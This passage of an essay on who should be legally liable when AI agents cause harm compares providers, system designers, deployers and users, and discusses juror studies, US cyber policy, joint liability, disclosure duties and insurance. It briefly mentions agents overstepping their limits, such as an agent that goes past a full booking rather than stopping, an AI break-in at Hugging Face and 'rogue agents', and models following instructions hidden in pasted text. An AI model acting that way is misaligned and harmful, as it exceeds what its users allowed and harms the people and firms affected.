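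A designer could have prevented the visa applications by blocking access to the live site. The fitness class is a harder case because the agent needed the booking site to do its job. The designer could have restricted the agent to the ordinary booking form, but nobody can foresee every obstacle an agent will meet. A model that reports that the class is full and stops would be better protection, and only the provider can train one.

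In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to blaming such events on the system's autonomy, because people designed the training, set the permissions and authorised the use. They are right, but those people often work for three different companies, so the argument does not single out the designer.

#### Providers sell finished agents

Moving responsibility to the system designer would change nothing for companies such as Anthropic that both provide models and design systems. It would mostly affect independent firms like the one in the example, which may have to compete with the provider's own agents. Responsibility for a model's faults could then pass from the provider to any competitor that used the model.

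One reply is that duties should follow the role, so a company that trains the model and builds the agent has both sets of duties. This would also stop a provider from excusing a missing permission check in its own agent as an unsolvable problem with the model. It would not help an independent firm deal with faults in a model it gets from a provider, so the provider would also have to remain responsible for those faults in its competitors' products.

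#### The nearest human takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) defines it as liability that falls on the nearest operator even though that person has limited control. At the wholesaler, that liability would fall on the salesperson who clicked "approve" on a harmful request after approving 50 harmless ones.

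In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that Calabresi's test leads to this mistake because the doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the harm often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the system's risks. Segal would place liability on the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern those risks at scale, based on who controls factors such as training data, model architecture and monitoring. This works well for a self-driving car whose maker controls all of them. For the sales assistant, the provider controls the training and the software firm controls most of the monitoring, so Segal's test would also divide responsibility.

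In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign blame for accidents involving generative AI. They gave 199 American mock jurors two accident descriptions each and asked them to divide the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

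About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When they had to reassign the AI's share, 71 of the 97 answers moved some of it to the user or the victim. Some of this shift is expected, because a juror who keeps the other three parties in the same proportions raises all their shares. But 26 of 95 answers put more blame on the user or the victim than a proportional split would.

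One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was left out of the split, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would then be entitled to $75,000. If the deployer had taken on the AI's share instead, the victim would have been entitled to $90,000.

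The jurors worked alone from short descriptions, so a real jury might decide differently. The study also treated the deployer as one company, with no separate model provider or system designer. Still, it gives some reason to fear that responsibility removed from the machine will not automatically move to the company behind it.

This objection counts more against moving responsibility to users than against moving it to designers. A rule that clearly made the software firm liable could protect the salesperson. But the firm can pass the risk on by adding an approval screen, so the rule would also need to allow this only when the person who clicks has the information and time to judge the request.

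### The 2023 cybersecurity strategy

The United States government has already considered shifting the burden of insecure software to its makers. Under President Biden, the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) argued that too much of this burden fell on individual users and small organisations, while software makers could ship products with insecure default settings and use their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract".

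The administration planned to work with Congress on a law that would hold vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would have stopped vendors with market power from excluding all liability in their contracts. A *safe harbour* would have protected companies that developed and maintained their software securely. The strategy also opposed placing responsibility on end users, or on the developer of an open-source component that another company put into a commercial product.

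The 2023 plan moved responsibility up the supply chain, from users to vendors, whereas the claim about agents moves it down, from model providers to system designers. Both would put more of it on the software firm that sells to the wholesaler. But a company that sells access to a model is also a vendor, quite unlike a volunteer whose free code ends up in someone else's product, so the plan gives little support for exempting the provider.

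Congress did not pass the law, and the Trump administration has since abandoned most of the policy. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget cancelled a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to following secure development practices (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), the March 2026 national strategy has about three pages of substance, compared with roughly 34 in the 2023 strategy, and does not mention new liabilities for American companies. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the strategy's promise to "address liability", but that sentence is about reducing the burden on business.

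The administration's position on AI is less consistent. In March, a White House policy framework recommended that states not hold AI developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The stranger who wrote the oven email might count as one of those other people, and the recommendation would then favour the provider. But in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI labs a "liability shield" and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

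Bessent's comments revive the idea of making suppliers pay, but without the 2023 plan's standard of care or its limits on contracts. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that lawyers still have few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents and how careful companies must be.

### Schneier's argument for the deployer

The security expert Bruce Schneier would hold the deployer responsible, not the designer. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) builds on the German ruling against Google and adds a point about incentives to Schneier's comparison of AI agents with human representatives. If a company could escape liability by using AI instead of people, it would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace them.

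Tests found errors in about 10% of Google's AI summaries. Schneier and Sanders calculate that Google, which handles more than five trillion searches a year, produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, though this assumes that every search produces a summary. They accept that making companies answer for their AI's mistakes could end some products, and they are content for AI lawyers and doctors to disappear if companies cannot run them profitably on those terms.

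Their rule gives the café owner a company she can identify, but a cap on the software firm's liability could leave the wholesaler with most of the cost. The rule would then put no pressure on the company that left out the permission check.

The rule also works badly when the deployer is a consumer. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when its agent buys something the customer does not want. flyingpenguin's *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* replies that the customer deployed that agent, so the customer would be liable under their own rule. This criticism is fair, and for consumer agents the rule would make more sense if it applied to the company that offers the agent commercially.

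### Ways to share responsibility

#### Joint liability with recourse

A court can also hold several companies liable and let them divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a leak costs a customer $20,000, and a court finds the software firm 60% at fault, the wholesaler 25% and the model provider 15%. Under *proportionate liability*, the customer must instead collect $12,000, $5,000 and $3,000 from them separately. If the software firm is bankrupt, she loses that $12,000.

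Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can collect the full $20,000 from the wholesaler, which can then recover the other companies' shares from them (*recourse*). If the software firm cannot pay, American law usually divides its share among the others in proportion to their fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. The wholesaler would cover $7,500 of the missing $12,000 and the provider $4,500. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid working with a firm that cannot pay its debts.

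Joint liability can be very hard on a rich defendant, and model providers would be obvious targets. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a company that is 1% at fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Some states therefore apply joint liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would impose it on anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. When their mock jurors learned the financial effect of such a threshold, they rarely moved their findings across it, so juries may not distort the facts to reach a preferred payment. For some discrimination claims involving automated decisions, Colorado's 2026 law instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

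Recourse also depends on contracts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, an AI company can require its clients to cover lawsuits that arise from their changes to the model or high-risk uses of it. A broad clause could leave the software firm paying the provider's share as well as its own. Joint liability would therefore work much better with a limit on such clauses, like the one in the 2023 strategy.

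#### Secure defaults

The software firm could deliver the assistant with automatic sending switched off and access limited to one record at a time. A wholesaler that leaves the settings unchanged would then have the safer version. If a wholesaler switches sending on, the log can record that choice, which gives a court a clearer basis for dividing fault.

This costs the designer little and protects the deployers with the least expertise. But if the product cannot do its advertised job with the protection on, nearly every deployer will switch it off. The designer should not be able to use that choice as a defence.

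Governments could also require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum increases investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that buy access. A very strict minimum reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

#### A duty to disclose weaknesses

A model provider usually learns about its model's weaknesses before anyone else. Suppose its tests show that a new version is more likely to follow instructions in text that users paste. If the provider had to tell its customers within a fixed time, a software firm using the model could block pasted emails or delay the upgrade. Holding the firm liable without that warning would make it pay for a danger it could not have known about.

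Providers already publish many test results, but American rules leave them a lot of discretion over what they disclose, even after an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A weakness that has not caused an incident is even less likely to meet that threshold.

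Publishing a weakness before anyone can defend against it would help attackers. Providers could warn affected customers privately first and publish the details later, as software companies often do. But a warning should not free them from all responsibility. The software firm can change its product in response to a warning about pasted text, but it can't know what to change from a general statement that "the model may make mistakes."

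#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would help when a firm is too small to pay for the harm it causes. *Delegation Rights* suggests that companies offering high-risk agents may have to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before certification. An insurer could also charge less to cover an assistant that opens only one record at a time, which would reward the software firm for adding the limit before anything went wrong.

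Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 wholesalers, each with a 5% chance per year of a leak that costs $20,000. It should expect about 500 claims a year, totaling $10 million, so it has to charge each wholesaler at least $1,000 a year. If the leaks are independent, the total will vary little from year to year. But if all the wholesalers use the same model and one new attack works on every assistant, the insurer could face $200 million in claims at once, which is 20 years of those premiums.

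An insurer would probably respond by capping its payments or excluding attacks that affect many customers at once. The 2023 strategy proposed studying a federal backstop for catastrophic cyber events, under which the government would support the insurance market when losses became too large. A backstop for agents would need conditions. If taxpayers covered the losses from a widespread model flaw and the provider contributed nothing, the company best placed to remove the flaw would again have too little reason to do so.
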